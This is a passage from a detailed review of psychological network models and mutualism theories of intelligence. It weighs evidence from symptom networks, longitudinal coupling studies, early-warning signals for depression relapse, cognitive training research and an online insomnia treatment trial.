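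The count of significant differences is weaker support than the correlations. Because the researchers tested 120 links at once, they had to apply a strict threshold. By a rough calculation for unpenalized links, a link would have to differ by about 0.24 between the two smallest samples, or 0.16 between the two largest, to count as significant. The average link has a strength of only about 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical link could be present in one sample and absent in another without the difference being significant. The highest count, eight, did come from the two largest samples.

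The two networks with the lowest totals come from the samples in which everyone had the disorder. Selection could explain this, because a diagnosis requires a minimum number of symptoms. Another possible explanation is that many of the refugees scored near the top of the scale, which also weakens correlations.

In *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*, Forbes's group reanalysed these four networks and two waves of depression and anxiety data from 403 people. The standard checks again suggested that the networks were stable and consistent. But when the group compared the links directly, 39–49% of the links in each network, for example, did not replicate across the pairwise comparisons.

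Both descriptions can be true of the same networks. For example, two samples might each produce a network with the same ten possible links. In the first, three strong links have values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and three weak links have values of 0.05. In the second, the same strong links have values of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.24, but three different links have values of 0.05. Half the links in each network are missing from the other, yet the values across all ten possible links correlate at 0.92. Correlating the ranks instead, as Fried and colleagues did, gives 0.50.

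The appropriate measure depends on what researchers want to claim. The correlations are enough to support the claim that nightmares and sleep problems go together in trauma patients, but not to interpret a particular weak link or its absence. Forbes and colleagues object that published studies routinely interpret such details. Critics replied that counting missing links treats each estimate as if it were exact, so links that differ only by sampling error count as failures. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *On unreplicable inferences in psychopathology symptom networks*, answered that unreliable estimates are exactly the problem. They seem right, at least about studies that draw conclusions from a single network without reporting how uncertain its links are.

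One remedy is to combine samples. *Meta-analytic Gaussian Network Aggregation* presents a method for this and uses the same four samples as its first example. Larger samples will settle many disputes about individual links, but they cannot show what causes the links. Networks would also replicate if a single factor caused all the symptoms in every sample, and links that arise from overlapping questions would replicate as well.

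### Central symptoms

In many network studies, researchers also look for the most central symptom, on the theory that the best-connected symptom contributes most to maintaining a disorder. Castro and colleagues list four measures of centrality. Degree is the number of links a symptom has, and strength is the sum of the sizes of those links, ignoring signs. Closeness is how near a symptom is to all the others along the links, and betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness and betweenness often vary considerably between samples, so researchers have focused mostly on strength.

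Chance also affects estimates of strength. In *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, Fried gives the example of a network of eight symptoms whose links are all equally strong, so every symptom is equally central. Suppose each symptom has a link of 0.1 with each of the seven others, giving it a strength of 0.7. With 400 people, each estimated link has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest and lowest estimated strengths will differ by about 0.35 on average. A researcher who ranked the symptoms would find that one was clearly the most central and another clearly the least, even though all eight are equally central.

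Researchers can check whether a ranking of symptoms by strength is stable by leaving out some of the participants and ranking the symptoms again. Strength can be reasonably stable in large samples. It passed the usual stability test in all four of Fried and colleagues' samples, and correlated at 0.63 to 0.75 between them. Intrusive memories, detachment and strong reactions to reminders of the trauma were consistently central, while amnesia for parts of the trauma was by far the least central on average.

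A stable ranking can still have the wrong explanation. Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar (2019) showed in *Problems with centrality measures in psychopathology symptom networks* that data generated by a latent factor also produce "central" symptoms. The formula for partial correlations in a one-factor model shows why. For example, suppose nine symptoms depend on one factor and do not affect each other. One has a loading of 0.8, seven have loadings of 0.6 and one has a loading of 0.4.

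| Loading on the factor | Strength in the network |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 |

The symptom with a loading of 0.8 looks like the hub of the network because it is the best indicator of the factor, but changing it would not change any other symptom. Amnesia is consistent with this reading, since Fried and colleagues point out that it also stands out in factor models of post-traumatic stress, where it fits poorly with the other symptoms.

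Starr and Falk (2023), in *Comparison of latent variable and psychological network models in PROMIS data*, fitted both kinds of model to 16 questionnaire forms covering nine areas of mental and physical health and compared centrality with factor loadings. The two corresponded less closely than in earlier research, though in a similar pattern. Starr and Falk also used the networks to group the questions, but most of the time the groups did not match the areas the questionnaires were designed to measure. They conclude that the two kinds of model may complement each other.

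The weaker correspondence between centrality and factor loadings means that the two are not always equivalent. The part of centrality that loadings don't explain is not necessarily causal influence, because real questionnaires rarely have just one factor, and two questions with similar wording raise each other's strength centrality.

Centrality would be hard to interpret even if all the links were causal. The network doesn't show the direction of the links, so a central symptom may affect the others or only be affected by them. A high loading on g is ambiguous in the same way under mutualism. Fried and colleagues add that a symptom can matter for reasons other than its centrality, and that no clinician would ignore suicidal thoughts because they had few links. They still consider the most central symptom a viable guess for where to intervene if one knows nothing else about a patient, but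 this assumes that the links are at least partly causal.

### Are patients' networks more strongly connected?

Borsboom's theory implies that people with strong links between symptoms are vulnerable to lasting disorders. One-time surveys seem to offer a test, since researchers can add up the strengths of the links in each group's network and compare the totals. Castro and colleagues cite studies that found higher totals in clinical groups than in healthy ones, and in people whose symptoms later persisted than in those who recovered.

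Comparisons before and after treatment are less favourable to the theory. In some, connections were weaker at discharge, though not significantly, while in others they had become stronger.

But these totals depend on how much people in a group differ from one another. Healthy people mostly report no symptoms, so their answers vary little, which can weaken the estimated links. After treatment the links can become stronger, because the group now mixes people who have recovered with people who have not. Suppose that symptoms are uncorrelated among patients at admission, and that treatment then lowers every symptom by 1.5 standard deviations in half of the patients and has no effect on the rest. At discharge, any two symptoms correlate at 0.36, although no symptom has affected another in any of these patients.

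## Repeated measurements of abilities and symptoms

The correlation between vocabulary and reasoning on a single day doesn't show which ability, if either, influences the other. Testing the same people again shows how well earlier vocabulary predicts later reasoning, and how well earlier reasoning predicts later vocabulary. Later scores cannot affect earlier ones, so each of these relationships can be evidence for only one direction of influence. But something else may still have produced both the earlier and the later score.

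### A model of change

In the latent change score model, the change in a person's score between two occasions depends on where the person started:

change in reasoning = constant + self-feedback × earlier reasoning + coupling × earlier vocabulary + remainder

change in vocabulary = constant + self-feedback × earlier vocabulary + coupling × earlier reasoning + remainder

Each equation has its own values for the constant, the self-feedback and the coupling. Self-feedback is usually negative. In the 2017 data of Kievit and colleagues, a simpler version of the first equation, without vocabulary, gave an expected change of 10.17 − 0.331 × the earlier score. The highest score anyone reached on this reasoning test was 35. Someone who started at 25 would gain 1.9 points, and someone who started at 33 would lose 0.8. Higher scorers are expected to gain less partly because very high scores tend to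 include some luck, and partly because people near their peak have less room to improve.

The theories differ in their predictions about coupling:

- Under g theory, both couplings are zero. The scores change together because g changes.
- Under investment theory, Cattell's idea that people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, earlier reasoning increases the gain in vocabulary, but not the reverse.
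- Under mutualism, both couplings are positive.

Adding earlier reasoning to both sides of the first equation turns it into an ordinary regression of later reasoning on the two earlier scores, which is the older cross-lagged panel model. Kievit and colleagues consider that model less suitable for studying change, but with two occasions and one test per ability, the coupling has the same value in both models. Objections to cross-lagged models therefore apply here too.

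### Teenagers and young children

Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. The participants defined words, which tested vocabulary, and chose the missing piece of visual patterns, which tested reasoning. On a standardized scale, the coupling from vocabulary to gains in reasoning was 0.20, and the coupling from reasoning to gains in vocabulary was 0.14. A person one standard deviation above average in vocabulary gained roughly 0.4 points more in reasoning than someone with average vocabulary and the same starting reasoning score. The standard deviation of the reasoning scores was 3.2 points, so the effect is small, although small effects can add up over a childhood.

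The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly (χ² = 0.13 with 2 degrees of freedom), while the investment model (26.3 with 3) and the g model (30.1 with 3) fitted much worse. Kievit and colleagues calculated that the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than the others to be the best of the three.

This comparison is less decisive than it sounds. With two tests on two occasions, a model with both couplings, both self-feedbacks and correlated remainders can reproduce any correlations among the four scores. The mutualism model's only two restrictions rule out direct effects of age on the changes, so its excellent fit was nearly guaranteed. The g model's disadvantage also depended on how it treated age. When Kievit and colleagues let age affect the tests directly as well as through g, the mutualism model's lead in the BIC fell from 29 points to 7. By the usual conversion, this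 reduces the odds in its favour from about 2,000,000:1 to 35:1.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) replicated this work with younger children in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, which analysed the scores of 227 children at about 6, 7 and 8 years of age. The mutualism model again fitted best and the g model worst. To check whether the comparison was biased towards mutualism, they simulated 1,000 data sets of the same size from a g model. Using the AIC, they correctly selected g in 999 of them. They estimated that a study of this size would detect a coupling of 0.1 in 73% of cases and one of 0.2 almost always. The simulation shows that the comparison could have favoured a simple g model, but it does not rule out alternatives other than mutualism.

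Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, followed 501 children from about age 8 to 13, deliberately including many with poor language. The children matched spoken words to pictures and copied patterns with coloured blocks. Fewer than 200 took the last round of tests, partly because of school closures during the pandemic. The standardized couplings from the three studies are similar:

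| Study | Age | Vocabulary on gain in reasoning | Reasoning on gain in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, 2017 | 14–25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues, 2019 | 6–8 | 0.33, then 0.45 | 0.22, then 0.28 |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 7–13 | 0.22, then 0.33 | 0.17, then 0.29 |

Kievit and colleagues predicted in 2017 that coupling would be stronger in younger children. The 2019 estimates are all consistent with this, but only the differences for the effect of vocabulary on reasoning were statistically significant. The standardized values also depend on how much people's scores and gains vary. In the studies with three occasions, the models kept the unstandardized coupling the same in both intervals, so the apparent increase within each row comes only from standardization. Standardization could also explain part of the difference between age groups.

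### Null and one-way results

Of the 501 children, 129 had a language disorder. Griffiths and colleagues found no difference in coupling between these children and the others, and took this as evidence against language impairments that leave other abilities untouched. But the estimates are imprecise even in the full sample, where the 95% confidence interval for one coupling runs from 0.06 to 0.61, so the study could have missed a considerable difference between the groups. The study also compared mutualism only with models that lacked one or both couplings, not with a g model.

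Griffiths and colleagues describe two studies in which coupling was weaker or absent. In the first, reading predicted later gains in IQ among typical readers but not among poor readers. They suggest that dyslexic children can avoid reading, whereas no child can avoid spoken language. In the other study, adding coupling between vocabulary and reading comprehension improved the model for 14,146 typical pupils but not for 627 pupils with learning disabilities. The latter group may have been too small to show an effect.

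A German study of primary schools found that cognitive ability predicted later mathematics achievement, with only weak effects in the other direction. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, used annual tests from the first to the fourth grade. Adding paths from mathematics to later cognitive ability significantly improved the model's fit, but each path was below 0.20, the smallest effect they considered relevant in practice. They concluded that the evidence favours the traditional view that intelligence shapes achievement. Two earlier studies of children whom schools had assessed for special education had reached the same conclusion.

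The German result is weaker evidence against mutualism than the study's conclusion suggests. The study started with 1,726 children, but the main analysis includes only the 366 with complete data, and the final model fitted poorly (RMSEA 0.14). The threshold of 0.20 is also stricter than it looks, because cross-lagged paths predict later scores, not gains. Expressed as a path to later scores, the strongest coupling in the 2017 study would be only about 0.14, which Fiedler and colleagues would have classed as irrelevant in practice. Measurement alone can produce the remaining finding, an asymmetry between cognitive ability and mathematics.

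### Coupling without any influence

Suppose nobody's abilities change between two test sessions, and neither ability affects the other. A general factor accounts for 49% of the variance in each test, a lasting skill specific to the test for 41%, and chance error for 10%. Each test then correlates at 0.90 with itself across sessions, and all correlations between different tests are 0.49. Fitting the change equations to these correlations gives 0.14 for both standardized couplings. If chance error instead accounts for 20% of the variance and the specific skill for 31%, both couplings are 0.20. Kievit and colleagues found these two values in 2017.

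The couplings appear because the earlier reasoning scores contain measurement error. Of two teenagers with the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary is more likely to have scored below their true reasoning ability, and so is likely to do better the next time. The 2019 study adjusted for error using the tests' published reliabilities, but these describe how consistent the items are within a session, so they may miss variation from day to day.

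A one-way pattern can arise in a similar way. Suppose one unchanging factor affects both cognitive ability and mathematics, with a loading of 0.9 for ability and 0.6 for mathematics. The ability test then correlates at 0.81 with itself a year later, and the mathematics test at only 0.36. Earlier ability predicts later mathematics with a coefficient of 0.49, while the reverse coefficient is 0.14. A researcher might conclude that ability drives mathematics, although neither affects the other. The German tests showed a similar difference. From first to second grade, the path from one year's score to the next was 0.77 for cognitive ability but 0.34 for mathematics.

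In both examples, a suitable g model would fit the data perfectly, so the model comparison in the Kievit studies is better evidence for mutualism than the couplings are. But it does not rule out an unmeasured cause, such as good schooling, that improves vocabulary first and reasoning later. Earlier vocabulary would then correlate more strongly with later reasoning than earlier reasoning would with later vocabulary. A single factor with constant loadings cannot produce this difference, so the g model would fail to fit even though neither ability helped the other. The remainders also correlated in both studies, at 0.10 among the older participants and 0.30 among the children, which suggests that other influences affected both abilities. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that g and mutualism operate together.

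Another problem, the psychologist Ellen Hamaker and her colleagues argued in 2015, is that ordinary cross-lagged models mix lasting differences between people with changes within each person. Their solution, the random-intercept cross-lagged model, gives each person a stable level on each test and uses only deviations from that level to estimate coupling. It tests whether a child whose vocabulary is higher than usual for that child later does better than usual in reasoning. In the two examples above, the deviations are pure chance, so this model would correctly find no coupling. The 2019 study fitted such a model and again found positive coupling in both directions. This is some of the best longitudinal evidence for mutualism, though it comes from only 227 children tested three times.

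Under mutualism, coupling itself produces lasting differences between people. By removing these differences, the correction may remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. It also does not account for hidden causes that change over time, such as a move to a better school.

Even if the couplings are causal, they may not work the way mutualism proposes. Kievit and colleagues suggest that a good vocabulary may help children break a pattern into rules and keep these in mind. But they also suggest that vocabulary may improve reasoning through other people's responses, as when teachers notice a child's vocabulary and offer more demanding classes.

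### A network for one person

Researchers who study symptoms can measure much more often, because people can report their mood on a phone several times a day. A lagged network predicts each state from all the states in the previous report:

state i now = constant + Σⱼ linkᵢⱼ × state j at the previous report + remainder

The sum includes state i itself, whose own link is its tendency to persist. In principle, researchers can estimate all of this from a single patient's reports. A network of five states has 25 links, and one of 17 states has 289. Five reports a day for four months give at most about 480 pairs of successive reports, excluding overnight gaps, so each link has a standard error of roughly 0.05 at best. A personal network is therefore about as uncertain as one estimated from a survey of 400 people, even assuming that the links stay the same for four months.

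Pooling many people makes the estimates more precise, but the result need not describe any of them. Suppose worry leads to insomnia in half of the patients and insomnia leads to worry in the other half, each with a link of 0.4. The average network has a link of 0.2 in each direction. Together these links form a feedback loop, which is supposed to keep a disorder going, but no patient has one. One-time surveys are even less informative about individuals because they only compare people with each other. People who generally sleep badly may worry more than good sleepers even if none of them worries more after a bad night.

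In *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change*, Lydon-Staley, Cornblath and colleagues (2020) regard studies of lagged associations as strong evidence that symptoms affect one another. This seems too strong, since the objections to coupling between abilities also apply to symptoms. For example, an argument at work can make someone tense in the afternoon and sleepless at night, even if the tension does not cause the sleeplessness.

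Lagged networks can also miss real causes. Andreasson, Schenström and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Causal Networks*, point out that brooding may cause sadness within minutes, long before the next report, while inactivity may cause fatigue only after weeks. They also mention avoidance. A person who stays at home to avoid anxiety may never report any, so the network cannot show why they stay at home.

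### Slower recovery as a warning

The network theory of mental disorders implies that people with strong links between symptoms can tip suddenly into depression. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. Suppose that a fraction φ of any deviation from a person's usual mood remains at the next report, while new disturbances of constant variance keep arriving. Then φ is the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive reports), and

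variance of mood = variance of the disturbances / (1 − φ²)

| φ | Reports until less than 10% of a disturbance remains | Variance of mood if disturbances have variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.26 |

In the earlier example of a strongly linked symptom network, 39% of a small disturbance remains after one step when the threshold is 3.0. At 2.6, just before the healthy state disappears, 87% remains. Rising autocorrelation and variance might therefore warn of a relapse before the symptoms get worse.

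The best-known evidence comes from *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers, 2016), which reports on a single 57-year-old man with several past episodes of depression who gradually stopped taking an antidepressant. He rated his mood up to ten times a day and completed 1,474 reports over 239 days. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the dose would start to fall. His depressive symptoms jumped around day 127. Before the jump, autocorrelation and variance rose, and the links between his mental states became stronger and more numerous.

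The result fits the theory, but the dose was falling from day 42 to day 98, and withdrawal could have made his moods more variable and persistent whether or not he was near a tipping point. Two later papers used the same data. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* found that the signals also indicated that his symptoms would get worse rather than better, and *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* tested other monitoring methods on his reports. All of these results come from one person.

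Such signals would not be evidence for a network over a common cause in any case, because the formula for the variance describes a single mood, and one hidden variable with a tipping point would slow down in the same way.

### Hits and false alarms

A useful warning signal appears in people who are about to relapse and rarely in others. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants, collecting an average of 524 reports from each. Signals preceded only 32.9% of recurrences, but they were more than three times as numerous in people who relapsed as in those who stayed well. Trends in variance differed significantly between the groups, but trends in autocorrelation, the more direct measure of slow recovery, did not.

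Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, looked for signals in 17 moods and symptoms of 20 patients. Eleven patients had at least one sudden shift into depression or mania. A signal in at least one state preceded every shift, but signals were also common in patients without any. The table shows the average number of states, out of 17, with a signal:

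| Signal | Before depression | Before mania | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising autocorrelation | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Rising standard deviation | 2.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

For autocorrelation and depression, this amounts to a hit rate of 26% per state and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Bos and colleagues nevertheless report that an autocorrelation signal raised the probability of a depressive shift from 36% to 46%. The 46% is an average of separate calculations for the 17 states, and putting the average hit and false-alarm rates into the same formula gives only 37%. The absence of a signal did not make a depressive shift less likely. The probability that none would follow was 63%, compared with 64% without any information.

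Some states seemed to do much better. For example, signals in worry and in being "full of ideas" never occurred in patients without a shift, but this comparison included only seven such patients. Even if all states were equally prone to false alarms, one would expect three or four of the 34 combinations of state and signal to produce none among seven people by chance. Bos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and do not think the signals are ready for clinical use.

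The evidence from larger groups is no more encouraging. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression* also analysed six months of daily reports from 122 young adults at increased risk of mental health problems. In the main analysis, the signals correctly predicted the direction of change in symptoms for one in four people, which was no better than chance. In a second analysis, they did so for one in five, which was better than chance.

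In *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) conclude that there is little support for using these signals in clinical psychology. Several of them had worked on the studies described above. They note that people with mental health problems often have higher autocorrelation and variance than others, but this does not show that either rises within a person before a relapse. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, which describes the large WARN-D study, also leaves open which signals will be useful.

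These failures do not refute the network theory, because slowing down should occur only before certain kinds of change. If the death of a partner pushes someone into depression, there may be no gradual loss of stability beforehand. Researchers may also have measured the wrong moods, or measured them too rarely. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the prediction hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which relapses should come with a warning.

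A simpler warning sign, an increase in restlessness, worked better. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, monitored 41 people in remission who were stopping antidepressants and compared each person's restlessness with their own earlier level. They detected an increase in 68.3% of those whose depressive symptoms returned and in 26.3% of the comparison group. If half of all patients relapsed, a detected increase would correctly predict relapse 72% of the time. This could be useful in treatment, but it is not evidence of a tipping point, because increasing restlessness may be an early part of the relapse.

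### Networks that patients draw

Another way to obtain a personal network is to ask the patient. In Andreasson and colleagues' method, people look through a list of 26 problems and choose the ones they have had almost every day for two weeks. They rate each problem's severity, then divide 100 percentage points among its causes, which can be their other problems or "don't know/other causes". The program draws the answers as a network with arrows. Unlike a lagged network, this network can include slow effects and avoidance. Most people finish in less than an hour, while a lagged network takes months.

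In an earlier test with 231 adults who had screened positive for depression, the centrality of the problems correlated at 0.81 when people repeated the questionnaire immediately. Fifty therapists who had never met these people examined networks from that test. They judged that 57% of the networks were logical and that 55% explained what maintained the person's depression.

Andreasson and colleagues then asked therapists to use the method with their own patients. The networks of the five patients in the final sample differed greatly. One woman described a loop in which inactivity led to weight gain, weight gain to exhaustion, and exhaustion to inactivity. One man's network had no loops, and he attributed only 37% of the causes of his problems to other problems on the list. Another woman had flashbacks and wrote that her former partner had found out her address. Andreasson and colleagues suggest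 that she probably needed safety and support more than psychotherapy, and a network limited to symptoms would not have shown this.

Patients and therapists mostly rated the networks as useful, but nine of the original 14 pairs dropped out of the analysis because of incomplete questionnaires, so the remaining five may have been unusually enthusiastic. The therapists' agreement with the arrows is weak support for them, because the therapists had seen the network before they gave their opinion. Andreasson and colleagues also note that therapists' own accounts of what maintains a patient's problems tend to have low validity.

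These networks show what patients believe about the causes of their problems. These beliefs can matter in treatment even if they are wrong. For example, a patient who thinks that exhaustion makes exercise impossible may stay inactive, which could prolong the exhaustion. People probably overlook some slow effects and overestimate obvious ones, such as the effect of a bad night on concentration. Andreasson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how well the arrows match causal relations established by experiment.

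## Experiments and treatments that change one part

If a programme directly improves only children's vocabulary, their reasoning should also improve if mutualism explains the correlation between the two, but stay the same if a common cause does. An experiment can test this, but researchers need to know how large an effect to expect and whether the programme directly changed only vocabulary.

### How far a change should spread

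In the example with 16 abilities and links of 0.05, suppose an intervention raises the limit K of one ability by one standard deviation, or 0.5 points. The final level of that ability rises by 0.57 points and that of each other ability by 0.095. Since the abilities have a standard deviation of 0.68, these are gains of 0.84 and 0.14 standard deviations. Each of the other abilities gains a sixth as much as the targeted one, far less than their correlation of 0.51 might suggest. This calculation, like the others on spreading below, applies the formulas of van der Maas and colleagues but does not appear in their paper.

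A person's average over all 16 abilities still rises by a quarter of its standard deviation, or almost 4 points on an IQ scale, and about 70% of this rise comes from small gains in the 15 untrained abilities.

If links are stronger within groups of abilities than between them, the change spreads less evenly. Links of 0.10 within groups and 0.035 between them gave realistic correlations earlier. With these values, each of the other abilities in the trained ability's group gains 0.19 times as much as the trained ability, and each ability outside the group gains 0.13 times as much. Effects on abilities outside the group should be about two thirds as large as effects on the other abilities in it.

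Van der Maas and colleagues expected little from such interventions. They wrote that changing a single variable in a complex system often has no effect, and that training working memory or mental speed might not raise general intelligence. They returned to their comparison with lakes, where removing most of the fish sometimes clears the water better than reducing the fertilizer that probably made it murky. This warning is fair for complex systems in general, but their own equation is simple enough to give definite predictions.

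### When a gain should fade

This assumes that the intervention raises an ability's limit. Training might instead raise only the ability's current level, as if the person had moved ahead on the growth curve. In the mutualism model, final levels do not depend on starting levels, so such a gain eventually disappears.

Take an adult whose limits are all 3 and whose abilities have settled at 12. Near these levels, a set of small deviations d changes at the rate

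dd/dt = −24(I − M)d

where 24 is the growth rate of 6 multiplied by 12/3. If training raises one ability by a small amount, the fraction of that gain present at time t is

trained ability: (1/16)e^(−6t) + (15/16)e^(−25.2t)

each other ability: (1/16)(e^(−6t) − e^(−25.2t))

The other abilities gain at most 3% of the original boost, and by the time they peak, the trained ability has lost 82% of its gain.

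If continued practice instead keeps the trained ability at its higher level, the other abilities have time to respond. Each eventually gains a sixth as much as the trained ability, exactly as if the limit had changed.

| What the training does | Lasting gain in the trained ability | Lasting gain in each other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the ability's limit | 1 | 0.17 |
| Keeps its level raised through continued practice | 1 | 0.17 |
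| Raises its level once | 0 | 0, after a peak of 0.03 |
| Improves only the score on the trained test | 0 | 0 |

### Cognitive training

Researchers have tried to raise general ability by training people on working memory tasks, video games, music and chess. They distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that have little in common with it. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. Training produced near transfer. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero when they included only studies whose control group also did some engaging activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

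*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) had earlier found the same pattern for chess, music and working memory training, with smaller effects in better-designed studies. Other reviews are slightly less negative. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of training for mental processes; ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a 2026 review of nine studies, describes near transfer as consistent and far transfer as variable and often absent.

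Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects do not exist. This is a little stronger than their data allow, because their overall average could be off by about 0.03 in either direction, judging by the error variance they report. Their ten corrected averages all lie between −0.03 and 0.02, although ten independent estimates as precise as these would usually span about 0.17. The correction for publication bias may have made the averages more similar, so their close agreement adds little support for Gobet and Sala's claim that the effect is the same for every kind of training.

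How strongly this result counts against mutualism depends on what the training changed. If training improved an ability by 0.3 standard deviations by permanently raising its limit, the model with groups implies a far-transfer effect of about 0.04, just outside the margin of error. If the same improvement was only in the ability's current level, the effect would be at most about 0.01 in the equal-link example, too small to detect. The studies are therefore evidence against strong links but little evidence against many weak ones. They are stronger evidence against the idea that working memory is a central ability supporting most others, because researchers have trained working memory more than almost anything else.

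Finding near transfer but no far transfer also seems to count against mutualism, since the model with groups implies that the two differ by only a third. But near transfer may often be the same skill used in a slightly different task. In Gobet and Sala's example, people train on a memory task in which they compare each item with the one two places earlier, and are then tested on a version with three places. They could improve on the second version without one ability having helped another.

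### Early gains that fade

Programmes for young children often have larger effects, but these tend to shrink. According to *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning*, children in early American programmes such as Head Start gained up to 7–8 IQ points, of which only 1–2 remained three years later. *Timing Matters* cites a broad meta-analysis in which 45% of the initial effect on cognitive skills remained after 6 to 12 months and 18% after one to two years. In another meta-analysis it cites, the effect of reading programmes lasted better, falling from 0.37 to 0.22 over an average of 11 months.

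Fade-out can occur even when children keep what they learned. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* reports that the advantage of children in the programme fell from 0.33 to 0.22, although their scores kept rising, because the control children improved more. The mutualism equation implies this narrowing if a programme gives children a head start without changing their limits, since the other children later reach the same final levels. However, the paper suggests other explanations, including extra help from control schools that had learned of their pupils' language difficulties.

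Fade-out therefore makes the poor results of training compatible with mutualism, but it is not evidence for mutualism, because a g theorist can say that the programmes taught skills specific to certain tests, which the children then stopped practising. Gains that disappear and come back would also be hard to explain with the equation. *Effects of a parenting and unconditional cash transfer intervention on child development* describes a hypothesis of this kind, in which early benefits are hard to see in IQ scores in middle childhood but re-emerge in adolescence as more complex skills develop. If all abilities have returned to the levels they would have reached without the programme, gains can re-emerge only if the programme changed a limit, a link or the child's later environment.

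Some intervention effects last for years. *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last in the Long Run?* cites a 20-week preschool programme that still had an effect of 0.22 on early reading three to five years later, among children whose parents had little education. It adds that language gains are more likely to last if the children go on to good schools, possibly because these schools keep the trained skills in use.

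### Years of schooling

School is a much longer intervention than any training programme. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, conclude from a review of large longitudinal studies and meta-analyses that longer education raises cognitive ability. They also find that more able children stay in education longer and that family resources affect both education and ability, so the correlation between schooling and test scores is larger than the effect of schooling itself.

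The benefit of schooling seems to last. People with more education score higher on cognitive tests throughout adulthood, but their abilities decline at about the same rate as everyone else's. In the mutualism model, a difference that lasts this long means schooling has changed the limits on each ability's growth or the links between abilities, or that educated people keep using what they learned. This would explain why schooling has lasting effects when a few weeks of training do not.

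But schooling changes several parts at once, because pupils learn to read, calculate, concentrate and take tests in the same years. Higher scores on many tests could therefore come from separate lessons, from a rise in g or from abilities that help each other. Lövdén and colleagues think that education and the various abilities probably influence one another during development. To test this, researchers would need to find out whether an extra year of school also improves abilities that schools do not teach. Even then, they would have to distinguish gains that spread from one ability to another from an increase in g, which should raise each test score in proportion to the test's loading on g.

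### An experiment that could count against mutualism

Most training studies are a weak test of mutualism because it can explain both success and failure. Other abilities may improve because they are linked to the trained one, or fail to improve because the training did not change the trained ability's limit. A stronger experiment would keep the trained ability at a higher level for long enough, perhaps years, because the other abilities should then respond whether or not the limit changed.

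Researchers would have to use several unfamiliar tests to show that training had improved the ability itself, and not just the score on the trained task. They should also work with children, since van der Maas and colleagues think that some abilities support one another only while they are developing. One group could train vocabulary and the other reasoning, and both could take both kinds of test. If each ability helps the other, the vocabulary group should first pull ahead in vocabulary and then partly catch up with the other group in reasoning, and vice versa. If the two programmes were equally demanding, motivation would be less likely to explain the results.

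A study that tests whether training one ability improves another would have to be large. If training raises an ability by 0.3 standard deviations and a sixth of that gain carries over to another ability, the second ability rises by 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a study needs about 6,300 children in a trained group and as many in an untrained group. It needs about 2,300 per group if scores from before the training explain 64% of the differences in later scores. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence against links of the strength in this example.

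### Treating insomnia

Symptoms are easier to change than abilities. Psychological therapy for insomnia works well, so if poor sleep helps cause other symptoms, treating insomnia should improve them too. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, tested this with 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities. The trial randomly assigned half of them to Sleepio, an online programme of six sessions, and the rest to their usual care, which for most meant little or no treatment. The table shows how much more the Sleepio group improved, in standard deviations. The programme ended at week 10.

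| Outcome | Week 3 | Week 10 | Week 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.61 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Depression | not measured | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety | not measured | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Hallucinations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Nightmares | not measured | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Paranoia | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Mania | not measured | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Freeman and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that insomnia is a cause of paranoia and hallucinations. A network would produce roughly this pattern, with a large change in the treated symptom and smaller changes in the others. The effects lasted for three months after the programme.

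Symptoms of mania increased, however. Freeman and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect greater wellbeing, because the questionnaire includes items on cheerfulness, self-confidence and needing less sleep. If the increase is real, better sleep may make mania more likely, or the treatment may affect mania in another way, for example by limiting the time people spend in bed.

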